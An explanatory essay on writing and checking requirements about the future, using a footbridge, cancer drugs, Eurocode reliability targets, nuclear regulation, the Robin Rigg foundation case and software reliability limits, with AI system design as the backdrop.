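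Lewis's repair doesn't carry over directly to a 50-year requirement. Rust and repeated loading change the steel, and a test that held the steel as it was on opening day would leave out the changes the town is worried about. The town wants to include changes from ordinary use and exclude those caused by an army. It has to draw that line in the specification, perhaps by making each "load" on the list a 50-year history of specified crowds, weather and repainting. Such a specification describes an imaginary future, so a bridge can satisfy it on opening day even if the real 50 years turn out differently.

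Jennifer McKitrick argued in *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions* (2003) that some dispositions also depend on things outside the object. A key loses its power to open a door when someone changes the lock, even if nobody touches the key. A footbridge can lose its ability to carry a crowd when the river washes away the bed around its piers. "The bridge would hold" is therefore a claim about both the bridge and the ground, so the specification has to include the assumed ground conditions.

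When an AI system delivers only drawings, the claim needs one more condition because the bridge does not exist yet. The claim becomes that the bridge would hold under the listed loads if it were built from these drawings, with the stated steel and within the stated tolerances. This is close to Gillen's hypothetical world, but limited to the parts that affect the structure.

People also cannot always observe a disposition that a bridge has now. Engineers cannot load a bridge to destruction and then open it to the public, so for most of the list they have to infer from a model what the bridge would do.

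### Where the list of loads comes from

No bridge would survive every imaginable load. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, in *On Linking Dispositions and Conditionals* (2008), describe a sturdy concrete block that would break if it fell on one corner in exactly the wrong way. The block still isn't fragile, because it would survive nearly every other fall. On their account, an object has a disposition such as fragility if it would respond in the corresponding way, here by breaking, in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. For a footbridge, someone has to decide which cases are relevant and how much each should count.

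Suppose the list includes a crowd weighing 5 kilonewtons per square metre, or about seven adults on each square metre of deck. That entry doesn't refer to the future, but whoever chose 5 rather than 1 or 50 had a belief about the crowds that might come. Specifying present dispositions therefore still requires a forecast, but to write the list rather than to state the requirement.

The list can have omissions as well as wrong numbers. London's Millennium Bridge opened in June 2000 and closed two days later because it swayed sideways under crowds. The bridge could carry the weight, but walkers adjusted their steps to the sway, which made the sway worse, and design codes of the time gave engineers no standard way to allow for this. The bridge could have met a specification that listed only the usual loads. Engineers added dampers, and the bridge reopened in 2002.

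If experienced engineers write the list of loads, an AI system can take it as given without forecasting crowds or weather. This is reasonable for a footbridge, because people have built many of them and learned from the ones that failed. Nobody has flown a fusion rocket, so working out what its parts must withstand is a large part of the design work. Barnett and Gillen's argument is therefore much stronger for the rocket than for the footbridge. The obstacles that nobody can list in advance are, in effect, loads missing from the list.

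The report Gillen wrote with Barnett stressed that certain tasks require certain types of goals. In a later review of the report, Gillen explained that he now usually stresses that such tasks require true beliefs about reality. He thinks the two versions are equivalent, but that readers too easily read more into the one about goals than he means. The version about beliefs fits the list of loads well. An engineer can write a specification that doesn't mention the real future, but a town can rely on it only if the beliefs behind it are roughly true.

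### Curing a cancer

Barnett and Gillen's sample criterion for curing cancer also describes a disposition. They suggest asking for a treatment that can remove all of a patient's cancer cells while leaving the other cells intact and the patient otherwise unharmed. The word "can" makes this a statement about what the treatment would do if doctors gave it to someone, so a drug could meet the criterion without ever being used.

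Engineers can relate the bridge's disposition to things they can measure. Well-tested equations connect the strength of the steel and the size of each member to the load that the bridge would carry. Nobody has equations that connect the structure of a molecule to whether it would cure a patient. Gillen allowed that a definition of success without reference to future states of the world might exist, but the people designing the AI system don't know it, and he expected it to be relatively complicated. They can only describe the result they want, such as a patient who is alive and healthy.

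For a few cancers, researchers know part of the description. Chronic myeloid leukaemia depends on an abnormal enzyme, and the drug imatinib, which American regulators approved in 2001, blocks it. The drug's ability to block the enzyme is a present disposition that a laboratory can test in a dish. But researchers needed decades to identify the enzyme as the right target, and blocking it is not the same as a cure. In some patients the leukaemia cells mutate so that the drug no longer works, and the mutant cells may not exist when treatment begins.

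The future also matters to the criterion in two ways. Whether any cancer cells remain after treatment is a fact about the patient's body today, but scans can miss small groups of cells, so doctors have to wait for later evidence. If the same cancer grows back in year three, they learn that some cells survived. But if "otherwise unharmed" covers the rest of the patient's life, whether the treatment meets that condition depends on events that have not happened when treatment ends. Some cancer treatments, for example, cause heart disease or a second cancer years afterwards.

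One advantage drugs have over footbridges is that thousands of people can take the same drug. In a clinical trial, researchers compare patients who received the drug with similar patients who did not, and use the difference to estimate what it would do for others. If the trial is large enough, car crashes will kill patients at about the same rate in both groups, so they won't count against the drug the way the war counted against the bridge. Regulators can then rely on what has already happened to earlier patients, but they still have to assume that later patients will respond in much the same way.

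None of this helps an AI system that must choose this year among molecules nobody has taken. Its developers can ask for a molecule that kills tumour cells in a dish, spares liver cells and stays in the blood long enough to act. These are all present dispositions that a laboratory can test, but they are proxies for a cure, and many molecules that pass such tests later fail in patients.

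## How do engineers write "it will not fail" as a requirement?

Engineers can't guarantee that a bridge will never fail, so they limit the probability that it fails within a stated period. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* points out that absolute safety would take infinite resources, and that the realistic aim is to keep a structure fit for its purpose throughout its design life "at an acceptable level of probability". To apply such a limit, someone has to define failure, calculate its probability and decide how high a probability to accept. Most designers never do the calculation themselves, because the people who write building codes have already turned the limit into simpler rules.

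### Rules about thickness and rules about results

Engineers can write a prescriptive rule for what the designer must build, such as "use steel plates at least 12 mm thick", or a performance requirement for the result, such as "the deck must carry a full crowd for 50 years".

The thickness rule leaves the designer little to decide, and a clerk can check it from the drawings. But it still depends on a forecast by the people who wrote it. Suppose they calculated that the deck needs 9 mm of sound steel and expected rust to remove 0.05 mm a year. A 12 mm plate would then have 9.5 mm left after 50 years. On a seafront where rust removes 0.1 mm a year, the same plate would be down to 7 mm, and the deck would be too weak even though the drawings complied with the rule.

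Under the performance requirement, the designer can choose thicker plates, stainless steel, a strict repainting schedule or a deck made of reinforced plastic, which a rule about steel plates doesn't cover. The designer must then show that the choice will work by modeling rust and the load from crowds.

Engineers work at several levels between these extremes, three of which Köhler (2020) describes in *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making*. For ordinary structures, designers apply fixed safety factors and check that strength exceeds load. For structures with unusual uncertainties, they calculate a probability of failure and compare it with a target. For exceptional structures, they compare the expected costs and benefits of different designs directly. Writers of structural codes use the more detailed methods to set the numbers in the simpler ones.

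### Limit states and the reliability index

A limit state is the boundary beyond which a structure no longer meets a stated requirement. Ultimate limit states concern collapse and other loss of strength. Serviceability limit states concern ordinary use, such as the 120 mm limit on the footbridge's sag. Engineers usually accept a higher probability of too much sag than of collapse. The list of limit states grows with experience. The new edition of EN 1990, the Eurocode that sets the basis of design for the others, has an annex on footbridges that vibrate under walkers, the problem that closed the Millennium Bridge.

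For a single steel member, the calculation needs two quantities. The resistance R is the largest force the member can bear. The load effect S is the largest force that crowds, wind and the bridge's own weight will produce in it over 50 years. The member fails if R − S is below zero. Engineers can't know either quantity in advance, because steel and welds vary and future loads are uncertain, so they describe each with a probability distribution.

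If R and S are independent and each follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, then the margin R − S also follows one. The reliability index β measures how many standard deviations separate the average margin from zero:

β = (mean resistance − mean load effect) / √(sum of the variances)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. The formula subtracts the load from the resistance, but the two variances add, because uncertainty about the member's strength and uncertainty about the crowd's weight both make the margin less certain.

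Suppose that a member of the footbridge has a mean resistance of 300 kilonewtons (kN) with a standard deviation of 30, and that its 50-year maximum load effect has a mean of 150 kN with a standard deviation of 25. Then

β = (300 − 150) / √(30² + 25²) = 150 / 39.05 ≈ 3.84

The probability of failure is Φ(−β), where Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. For a β of 3.84, this is about 6 in 100,000. *Reliability*, from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), defines β as −Φ⁻¹(P), where P is the probability of failure and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. This definition lets engineers express any calculated failure probability as a β, even if the distributions behind it are not normal.

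Suppose that unforeseen corrosion lowers the mean resistance to 270 kN. The index falls to 120 / 39.05, or about 3.07, and the probability of failure rises to about 1 in 1,000. Losing a tenth of its strength has made the member about 17 times as likely to fail. This slightly overstates the danger if the rust builds up slowly, because the calculation applies the worst crowd load of the 50 years to the weakened steel, and that load might come in year 3, before much rust has formed.

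These figures are for one member. If the bridge had 20 such members that failed independently, and losing any one of them brought it down, the probability of collapse would be about 1 in 800. But one crowd loads all the members at once, so their failures would tend to coincide and the probability would be lower. Designers can also arrange the members so that others take over the load when one breaks.

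### The Eurocode targets

The Eurocodes are moving to a second generation. EN 1990-1:2023 already covers new structures. However, according to *Eurocode* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, designers in the UK should still use the first generation, which BSI will withdraw on 30 March 2028. Formichi (2025), in *EN 1990 ‘Eurocode’*, gives 3.8 as the central value of β in the new edition, which allows a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000 over 50 years. The footbridge member just meets this target when new but falls far short of it after the corrosion.

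National authorities set the targets. According to Formichi, who chairs the committee responsible for EN 1990, they should consider the consequences of failure, the cost of reducing the risk, public aversion to failure and how the structure would fail. The last of these matters because a beam that bends visibly before it breaks gives people time to leave, unlike a brittle one. The first generation of EN 1990 suggested a reliability index over 50 years of 3.3 for structures whose failure would do little harm and 4.3 for those whose failure would do the most. These correspond to failure probabilities of about 1 in 2,000 and slightly less than 1 in 100,000.

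A value of β means little without the period it covers. The first generation also gave a one-year target of 4.7 for ordinary structures, which is nearly equivalent to the 50-year target of 3.8. It allows a failure probability of about 1.3 in a million each year, which adds up to 6.5 in 100,000 over 50 independent years. Experts also disagree about how high the target should be. JCSS's *Target Reliability* sets a one-year target of 4.2 for the most common design situation, which permits about ten times as many failures as 4.7. Its other targets range from 3.1, for structures where failure matters little and safety is expensive, to 4.7, where failure would be grave and safety is cheap.

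Few designers calculate β for an ordinary bridge. They use the partial factor method, the default in the Eurocodes, in which they multiply each load by a safety factor and divide the strength of the material by another. The general factors are 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.5 for variable ones, although bridges have an annex of their own. Suppose that the weight of the deck produces 50 kN in the footbridge member and the crowd named in the code produces 100 kN. The load effect for design is then

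1.35 × 50 + 1.5 × 100 = 217.5 kN

Suppose the designer takes the member's strength as about 250 kN, the value that 95% of such members would exceed, and uses a material factor of 1.0. The member passes. After corrosion reduces the strength by 30 kN, that value is about 220 kN and the member still passes, although its calculated probability of failure is now 1 in 1,000.

Mismatches of this kind are common. Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, calculated β for 810 design situations in steel, concrete, timber, masonry, aluminium and foundations. Countries can choose among three ways of combining loads, for which the weighted average β was 3.74, 3.51 and 3.48. Under the option with the highest average, β for single situations ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, which corresponds to failure probabilities from about 1 in 120 to 1 in 300,000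 among designs that all exactly satisfy the same rule.

Köhler and colleagues could roughly halve the spread by giving each kind of load its own factor, such as 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for snow. Formichi quotes a warning about such a change from Vrouwenvelder, Dimova and colleagues, in *Reliability background of the Eurocodes*. They questioned its theoretical basis, saw no urgent need for it given the track record of existing structures, and worried about the cost. The code writers therefore gave considerable weight to how buildings had performed over decades, even though the calculation favoured a change.

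### Why engineers call these probabilities notional

Engineers call the 6 in 100,000 probability of failure notional because it comes from an agreed calculation and not from counting failures, so it doesn't mean that 6 of every 100,000 such footbridges will fall down.

One reason is that the calculation in EN 1990 leaves out gross human error, such as a designer entering the wrong load or a contractor leaving out half the bolts. The standard instead recommends measures to prevent such errors and limit their effects. If 1 bridge in 10,000 had a fatal mistake that nobody caught, mistakes would cause more failures than the 6 in 100,000 from weak steel and heavy crowds.

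The calculated probability of failure also depends heavily on the shape of the distributions. Engineers often describe the largest load in a period with a Gumbel distribution, which gives extreme values a higher probability than the bell curve does. If the footbridge's load effect follows a Gumbel distribution with the same mean of 150 kN and the same standard deviation of 25 kN, the probability of failure is about 8 in 10,000 instead of 6 in 100,000. It is hard to determine from data which shape is right, since a single bridge produces one 50-year maximum every 50 years. JCSS therefore calls for standardised types of distribution in these calculations, so that designs can be compared with one another even if both figures are wrong.

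Published estimates for the Eurocodes differ for similar reasons. Köhler and colleagues found averages below the target of 3.8, while *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* reports averages that generally exceed it. Both report large scatter. Köhler and colleagues note that countries have used all three ways of combining loads for roughly 20 years without any reported rise in failures, and they advise against making too much of the gap between their averages and the target.

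In his 2020 note, Köhler treats risk as an attribute of the analysis, not of the physical structure. On this view, a bridge has a reliability index (β) only relative to a particular model.

A notional figure can still help people choose between designs. Suppose slightly thicker steel would raise the member's mean resistance from 300 to 310 kN and lower its calculated probability of failure from about 6 to about 2 in 100,000. If a collapse would cost €20 million, the thicker steel is worth about €800. A further 1 in 1,000 chance that a gross error brings the bridge down whatever the thickness would make the total probability far higher, but it would barely change the difference between the two designs, so the thicker steel would still be worth about €800. Köhler uses this argument to defend the practice of ignoring gross error when setting targets. It works only for errors that extra steel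 would not help offset. He also adds a separate limit for designs that put lives at risk, because choosing the design with the lowest overall cost may mean spending less on saving lives than a society is willing to pay.

### The same requirement in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about what holds at different times. The philosopher Arthur Prior developed it in the 1950s, and computer scientists later adopted it to specify how programs should behave as they run. An engineer can use it to write the footbridge requirement in one line:

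Pr ≥ 0.99993 ( G[0, 50] ( R(t) > S(t) ) )

Here, t is the time in years since opening day, R(t) is the member's resistance and S(t) is the load effect, so R(t) > S(t) means the member is holding at time t. G, short for "globally", means "at every moment", and the interval [0, 50] limits it to the design working life. Pr ≥ 0.99993 means the condition inside the outer brackets must hold with a probability of at least 0.99993. The probability of failure is then at most about 7 in 100,000, in line with a β of 3.8.

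The order of the symbols matters. If the engineer wrote

G[0, 50] ( Pr ≥ 0.99993 ( R(t) > S(t) ) )

the bridge would need a 0.99993 probability of holding at each moment taken separately. This is a much weaker requirement, because many small risks can add up. If the bridge ran an independent 7 in 100,000 risk each year, it would have about a 1 in 290 chance of failing at some point in the 50 years. "Never unsafe on any given day" and "safe for 50 years" sound alike in English, and a contract could easily confuse them.

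The formula also handles rust better than the earlier calculation. If resistance never changed, the member would hold throughout the 50 years if and only if its resistance exceeded the maximum load in that period, which is the comparison behind β. Because rust reduces resistance over time, the formula compares each day's crowd load with the resistance of the steel left on that day.

A town can use the same notation for requirements that a single β doesn't express. To require that the bridge reopens within 30 days whenever it closes for repairs, an engineer could write

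G[0, 50] ( closed → F[0, 30 days] open )

where the arrow means "if … then" and F, short for "finally", means "at some moment in the interval".

Writing a requirement in symbols removes ambiguity about time, but "Pr" has no value until someone supplies a model of the loads and the steel. The footbridge member meets the requirement with normal distributions and constant resistance, but not when its load follows the Gumbel distribution. Writing the formula also doesn't settle whether a computer could prove that a design satisfies it.

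### Reactors and an "extremely low probability"

American reactor regulations set a similar requirement without giving a numerical limit. General Design Criterion 14, in *10 CFR 50 App A*, covers the reactor coolant pressure boundary, mainly the vessel, pipes and valves that hold hot, pressurised water. Engineers must design, fabricate, erect and test this boundary so that it has an "extremely low probability" of abnormal leakage, rapidly propagating failure and gross rupture.

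A leak may give the operators hours to shut the reactor down. In a rapidly propagating failure, a crack runs through the metal too fast for anyone to respond, and a gross rupture could drain the water that cools the fuel. The criterion covers all of these, but nobody can calculate a margin against "extremely low" because it isn't a number. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, judges whether a design meets the criterion. Although the criterion is a performance requirement, much of the evidence for meeting it is compliance with detailed, prescriptive codes for steel, welds and inspections.

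The criterion was also written for water-cooled reactors. A reactor cooled by liquid sodium runs at close to atmospheric pressure, so a rule about a pressure boundary fits it poorly. The NRC's *Guidance for Developing Principal Design Criteria for Non-Light-Water Reactors* explains how designers of such reactors may adapt the criteria.

Regulators also use numerical targets for a whole plant. The best known is for core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that seriously damage the fuel. The NRC's usual benchmark is 1 in 10,000. Power Magazine's *NRC Sets Stage for Advanced Nuclear with New Part 53 Rule* (2024) reported 94 licensed commercial reactors in the United States. If each were exactly at the benchmark, there would be about one core damage accident per century on average. The NRC has a separate benchmark for large early releases of radioactive material,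 because a damaged core does much less harm if the containment building holds.

Engineers estimate core damage frequency with a probabilistic risk assessment. They list events that could start an accident, trace what would have to fail next, and multiply the probabilities along each path. Suppose that a plant loses power from the grid 0.03 times a year, that each of its two backup generators fails to start once in 50 attempts, and that one time in ten nobody restores power before the fuel overheats. If the generators fail independently, both fail once in 2,500 attempts, and this path contributes

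0.03 × 1/2,500 × 1/10 = 0.0000012

or 1.2 core damage accidents per million years. The engineers then add up all the paths they have thought of.

This estimate depends heavily on the generators failing independently. If a shared cause, such as a flood in the generator room, disables both once in 500 attempts, the path's contribution rises about sixfold. In 2011 a tsunami flooded most of the backup generators at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. An assessment can include a flood only if somebody thinks of it, so a low core damage frequency is notional in much the same way as a high β.

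Numbers like these have become more important in American licensing. On 25 March 2026, the NRC approved Part 53, a new set of rules for commercial reactors that took effect on 29 April. The NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026) presents it as an alternative to the existing rules in Parts 50 and 52, which the NRC wrote mainly for reactors cooled by ordinary water.

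Risk assessment mostly supplements other requirements under the older rules. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that Part 53 makes it central to safety classification, emergency planning and security planning. Applicants also propose their own comprehensive measures of risk and the levels they intend to meet. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond, in its guide *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), tells developers to expect more freedom in design and more analytical responsibility. A designer could choose a measure that makes its own reactor look good, so the NRC has to judge the specification before it can judge the design.

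The rules are still changing. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul that would amend all three sets of rules, and its chairman hoped to have a final version ready for the commission around the end of the year or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. A narrower rule that the NRC finalised in October lets applicants support a commercial design with test data from federal demonstration reactors, but they must identify any difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*.

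### When the standard contains the error

In 2006 the energy company E.ON hired the contractor MT Højgaard to design and install 60 wind turbine foundations at Robin Rigg, in the Solway Firth between Scotland and England. The contractor finished in February 2009, and soon afterwards, according to the law firm Hugh James, the grouted connections in the foundations failed. In these connections, a steel sleeve fits over the pile in the seabed, and cement-like grout fills the gap and holds the two together.

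The contract required the foundations to comply with J101, an international standard for offshore wind turbines. One value in J101's formula for foundation strength was wrong by a factor of about ten, so engineers who followed the formula greatly overestimated the strength. A review found the error after a similar failure at Egmond aan Zee, a Dutch wind farm. The repairs at Robin Rigg cost €26.25 million, and the companies went to court over who should pay.

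An error of this kind reduces reliability far more than the ordinary variation in steel strength or crowd loads. If a faulty formula doubled the calculated strength of the footbridge member, its true mean resistance would be 150 kN, the same as the mean load effect. The calculated β would be 3.84, but the true β would be 0, meaning the member would be as likely to fail as to survive.

E.ON relied on another line in the contract's technical requirements, that the design "shall ensure a lifetime of twenty years in every aspect without planned replacement". Atkin Chambers' *MT Højgaard A/S (Respondent) v E.ON Climate & Renewables UK Robin Rigg* (2017) sets out the two meanings that the UK Supreme Court considered. The clause could be a warranty that the foundations would actually last 20 years, or an undertaking to supply a design that one could objectively expect to last 20 years.

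In the terms used for the footbridge, the warranty is an outcome-based criterion, while the undertaking concerns the quality of the design. One can be met without the other, as with the sound bridge that an army blew up and the defective one that never carried a full crowd. The word "objectively" rules out an expectation that rests only on a faulty formula, such as that of a designer who trusted J101 and wrongly expected the foundations to last.

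The High Court had held the contractor liable, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision because it thought the 20-year clause conflicted with the rest of the contract, including the duty to follow J101. According to HFW's *A Supreme Judgment That's Fit for Purpose* (2017), the Court of Appeal held that the contractor only had to use reasonable skill and care, which it had done. That test concerns the contractor's conduct, so a contractor can pass it even if the foundations fail.

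On 3 August 2017 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for E.ON. It saw some merit in the reading about the quality of the design, partly because of how the contract limited E.ON's remedies, but it didn't have to choose between the two readings. The contractor was in breach on either one, because the foundations had not lasted 20 years and their design was not fit to make them last that long.

The contractor was liable even though it had to follow J101. The technical requirements were expressly a minimum, and the contractor was responsible for identifying where the foundations needed a more rigorous design. Lord Neuberger, who gave the judgment, also relied on earlier cases in which courts had generally held contractors to a promise that a finished product would meet certain criteria, even if the customer had specified or approved a design that could never meet them. Each case still depends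 on the wording of its contract.

For the footbridge, this means the town can name both a standard and a result in the contract, and meeting the standard may not excuse a failure to achieve the result. The town can't check the 50-year result when it receives the drawings, but the clause still determines who pays if the bridge fails in year 8. The clause needs careful drafting, however. The Robin Rigg contract described the 20-year obligation in several slightly different ways, including a "design life" in one place and a "lifetime" in another. Bird & Bird (2017), another law firm, concluded that the meaning of a "design life" obligation was still unclear after the judgment, and advised companies to spell out what they intend.

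## How can a claim about the next fifty years be checked today?

Engineers can't observe a bridge's fiftieth year today, so they combine several partial checks, each of which assumes that the later years will resemble what they tested. Inspecting the bridge during its life shortens the time they must rely on that assumption.

### Checks before the bridge opens

The cheapest check is for a second engineer to repeat the calculation without seeing the original. British standards for major roads require a separate organisation to do this for complex bridges. The second engineer will probably catch a misplaced decimal point or a load that the designer forgot, but not an error that both of them share. At Robin Rigg, every engineer who applied J101's formula correctly would have got the same wrong answer. The check is therefore more useful if the second engineer uses a different method.

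A simulation needs two kinds of checking. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, for example by running it on a simple beam whose sag engineers can work out by hand. Validation compares the program's predictions with measurements of real structures. If the model predicts that the footbridge will sag 42 mm under a row of water tanks, and engineers then measure 43 mm, this is good evidence that the model's stiffness for the deck is about right. The match would be much weaker evidence if they had measured 43 mm first and adjusted the model until it agreed.

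A model can predict sag correctly because two errors cancel, for example if it treats the deck as too stiff and the ground as too soft. Measuring the sag at several points makes this less likely. But a model that correctly predicts sag under stationary water tanks could still be wrong about the effect of walkers who sway in step, and comparing predicted with measured sag gives no information about rust. An AI system that searches for high-scoring designs may also choose designs unlike any that engineers used to validate the model.

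A load test doesn't depend on the model in the same way, because the engineers load the actual bridge. The footbridge member from the reliability calculation has a mean resistance of 300 kN and a failure probability of about 6 in 100,000. If engineers put 225 kN through the member and it holds, they can rule out any lower resistance, and the probability of failure over 50 years falls to about 1 in 100,000. However, about 1 member in 160 would break during the test.

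The result applies to the steel as it was on the day of the test. If corrosion later removes 30 kN of strength, the tested member's probability of failure rises to about 5 in 10,000. That is half the figure for an untested member with the same corrosion, but still about seven times the Eurocode target.

### What a clean record can show

Engineers can also look at how similar bridges have fared. Imagine that they watch n bridges for 50 years each and none fails. If each bridge independently had a probability p of failing, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

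(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 bridges without a failure, engineers can be fairly confident that the probability is below 1 in 100. To support the Eurocode figure of 7 in 100,000, they would need to watch about 43,000 bridges for their whole lives without a failure. If one failed, they would need about 68,000.

Watching more bridges for a shorter time doesn't solve the problem. Two million bridges observed for one year would add up to nearly the same number of bridge-years, but if most of them were new, engineers would learn little about rust in year 40. The bridges also have to be comparable, and those that have already stood for 50 years have older steel and welds and carried different crowds. Bridge failures also aren't independent, since one flood can wash out several bridges on the same river.

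Two 1993 papers drew a similar conclusion about software that people's lives depend on. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed to fail in only one of every billion 10-hour missions, or about once every 10 billion hours. A tester would expect to wait 1.1 million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Such a strict requirement can be reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that one catastrophic failure per billion hours would still give a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of at least one over 30 years.

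Butler and Finelli also examined several ways to avoid the wait, including fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years at the program's normal running speed.

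Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, the versions fail independently and the system runs once a second, the chance of two failing together is about 1 in 100 million per hour. Without independence, it could be as high as about 1 in 100. Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions on a million inputs and found that far more errors coincided than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini give one reason, which is that some inputs are harder than others, so if one team mishandles an input, another is more likely to mishandle it too. Similarly, an engineer checking a colleague's bridge is more likely to make mistakes where the colleague did.

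Littlewood and Strigini asked how much confidence a tester should gain from seeing no failures. For someone with no prior knowledge of the system, they derived the formula

probability of surviving a further time t = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the time it has already run without failing. After 1,000 clean hours, this tester should give even odds on another 1,000, and odds of only about 1 in 1,000 on another million. High confidence therefore has to come mostly from what people knew before the test.

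They apply similar reasoning to the record of a design method. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nobody knew anything about it beforehand, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). An AI system whose first eight bridges had all met the requirement would therefore have a 90% expected chance with the ninth, assuming it was the same kind of job. This is far below the 99.993% that the town wants. Nobody could know that the first eight had met the requirement until those bridges were very old.

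Engineers know a good deal about a bridge before they test it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that branches of engineering other than software have well-tested theory, can build in a margin against stress, and can make small changes to designs that already work. A deck that holds 225 kN will almost certainly hold 200 kN the same afternoon. Software lacks this continuity, as the sag-warning program showed, so in this respect the footbridge is easier to check than the software on it.

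Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Butler and Finelli also concede that testing can measure it in slow systems. If a program receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to about 16 months. They thought such systems were rare in the field they were discussing.

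### Fifty years in nine months

Testers can't speed up a bridge in the way they can speed up a program, but they can speed up some of the chemistry that damages it. Many chemical reactions run faster when hot, and the Arrhenius formula estimates how much faster:

acceleration factor = exp[(Eₐ / k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Here Eₐ is the activation energy, roughly the energy barrier that molecules must cross to react, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 0.00008617 electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. Both temperatures are in kelvin.

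Suppose a supplier claims that the sensors measuring the footbridge's sag will last 50 years in a metal box at 40°C. Engineers believe that a reaction with an activation energy of 0.7 eV limits their life, and they test some sensors in an oven at 100°C. Then

(0.7 / 0.00008617) × (1/313 − 1/373) ≈ 4.17

and exp(4.17) is about 65. Fifty years in the box is therefore equivalent to about nine months in the oven.

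Small errors in the activation energy matter because the acceleration factor depends on it exponentially. If the true value is 0.6 eV, the factor is only 36, and nine months in the oven represents 28 years. The engineers can improve their estimate by testing at several temperatures. The limit on clean records also applies here, so if all 60 sensors survive, the engineers can conclude only that fewer than about 5% would fail.

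A more serious error is possible if a different process governs the sensor's life at 40°C. Say the 0.7 eV reaction would destroy a sensor after 80 years in the box, while a second process, with an activation energy of 0.3 eV, would destroy it after 20. Heating to 100°C speeds up the second process only about sixfold:

| Process | Life at 40°C | Life at 100°C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 eV | 80 years | 15 months |
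| 0.3 eV | 20 years | 40 months |

In the oven, the 0.7 eV reaction destroys every sensor first. The engineers see failures at 15 months, multiply by 65 and predict a life of 80 years, but the sensors in the box fail after 20. The oven results would not reveal the mistake, because no sensor there lasts long enough to fail in the other way. Testing at 60°C as well would help, although each test would then take years. Some processes, such as corrosion in a film of water that would dry out at 100°C, don't happen in a hot oven.

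Accelerated ageing is therefore most useful when engineers already know what will wear a part out. They can compare parts aged in the oven with old parts from real structures. If the damage looks different under a microscope, they have reason to distrust the factor of 65.

### Replacing one long forecast with several short ones

The town can inspect the bridge every few years and repair any damage it finds, rather than rely on a single forecast made in 2026. Suppose inspectors can detect a crack in a steel joint once it is 2 mm deep, and the crack becomes dangerous at 8 mm. If cracks grow by no more than 1 mm a year, the inspectors have six years to find one, and an inspection every three years would give them two chances. At each inspection, the engineers need to predict only that no crack will grow from undetectable to dangerous before the next one.

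This is much easier than predicting 50 years ahead, and each inspection also provides data for the next prediction. If the deck is losing 0.1 mm of steel a year instead of 0.05 mm, the town can learn this in year 6 and repaint. But the promise to the public now covers decades of inspections and repairs as well as the drawings, so the designer has to make the joints accessible to inspectors, and the town has to keep paying those inspectors.

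Nuclear reactor operators can sometimes test steel that has, in effect, aged more than the reactor vessel itself. Neutrons from the core gradually make the steel vessel more brittle, and replacing it is rarely practical. Operators therefore hang capsules of the same steel and weld metal inside the vessel, closer to the core than the wall is. If the samples receive neutrons three times as fast as the wall, after 10 years they have received the dose the wall will have received by year 30.

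Technicians remove a capsule and strike its notched samples with a heavy pendulum at various temperatures, measuring how much energy the steel absorbs before it breaks. From these results, engineers work out how the operator can heat, cool and pressurise the vessel without risking a brittle fracture. They still assume that a dose received in 10 years does about the same damage as one received in 30. But the steel, neutrons and temperature are close to those of the vessel, so they assume much less than in most oven tests.

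### The cracks at Civaux

An inspection programme also depends on a forecast, because someone has to decide where to look and what to look for. In 2021 EDF, which runs France's nuclear power stations, was looking for another kind of damage at its Civaux plant when it found cracks in pipes of the safety injection system. This system pumps borated water into the reactor if a large break occurs in the main cooling circuit.

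The scheduled checks were for thermal fatigue, in which repeated heating and cooling cracks the metal. According to EDF (2022), the previous ten-yearly inspection, in 2011, had found no defects. In October 2021, ultrasound picked up signals near welds on reactor 1, and EDF cut out the pipes. *Stress corrosion phenomenon detected on Civaux 1 and 2* (2022), by ASN, France's nuclear regulator at the time, reports that laboratory analysis found stress corrosion rather than thermal fatigue. In stress corrosion, tension in the metal and the chemistry of the surrounding water together make a crack grow.

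Engineers knew that stress corrosion could affect stainless steel, but *Stress Corrosion Cracking in French Reactors* (Simon, 2024) explains that they didn't expect it in these pipes. Earlier French cases had been between isolation valves, where the water chemistry can differ locally.

The forecast had also affected how inspectors read their results. ASN noted that the ultrasound method for thermal fatigue was less effective at detecting stress corrosion, and that inspectors may have classified some real signals as spurious. They had recorded such signals at two reactors of the same design, Chooz B1 and B2. EDF shut both down for further checks, and the first results from B2 resembled those from Civaux. So a clean inspection report meant only that inspectors had recognised no cracks using a method designed to find thermal fatigue.

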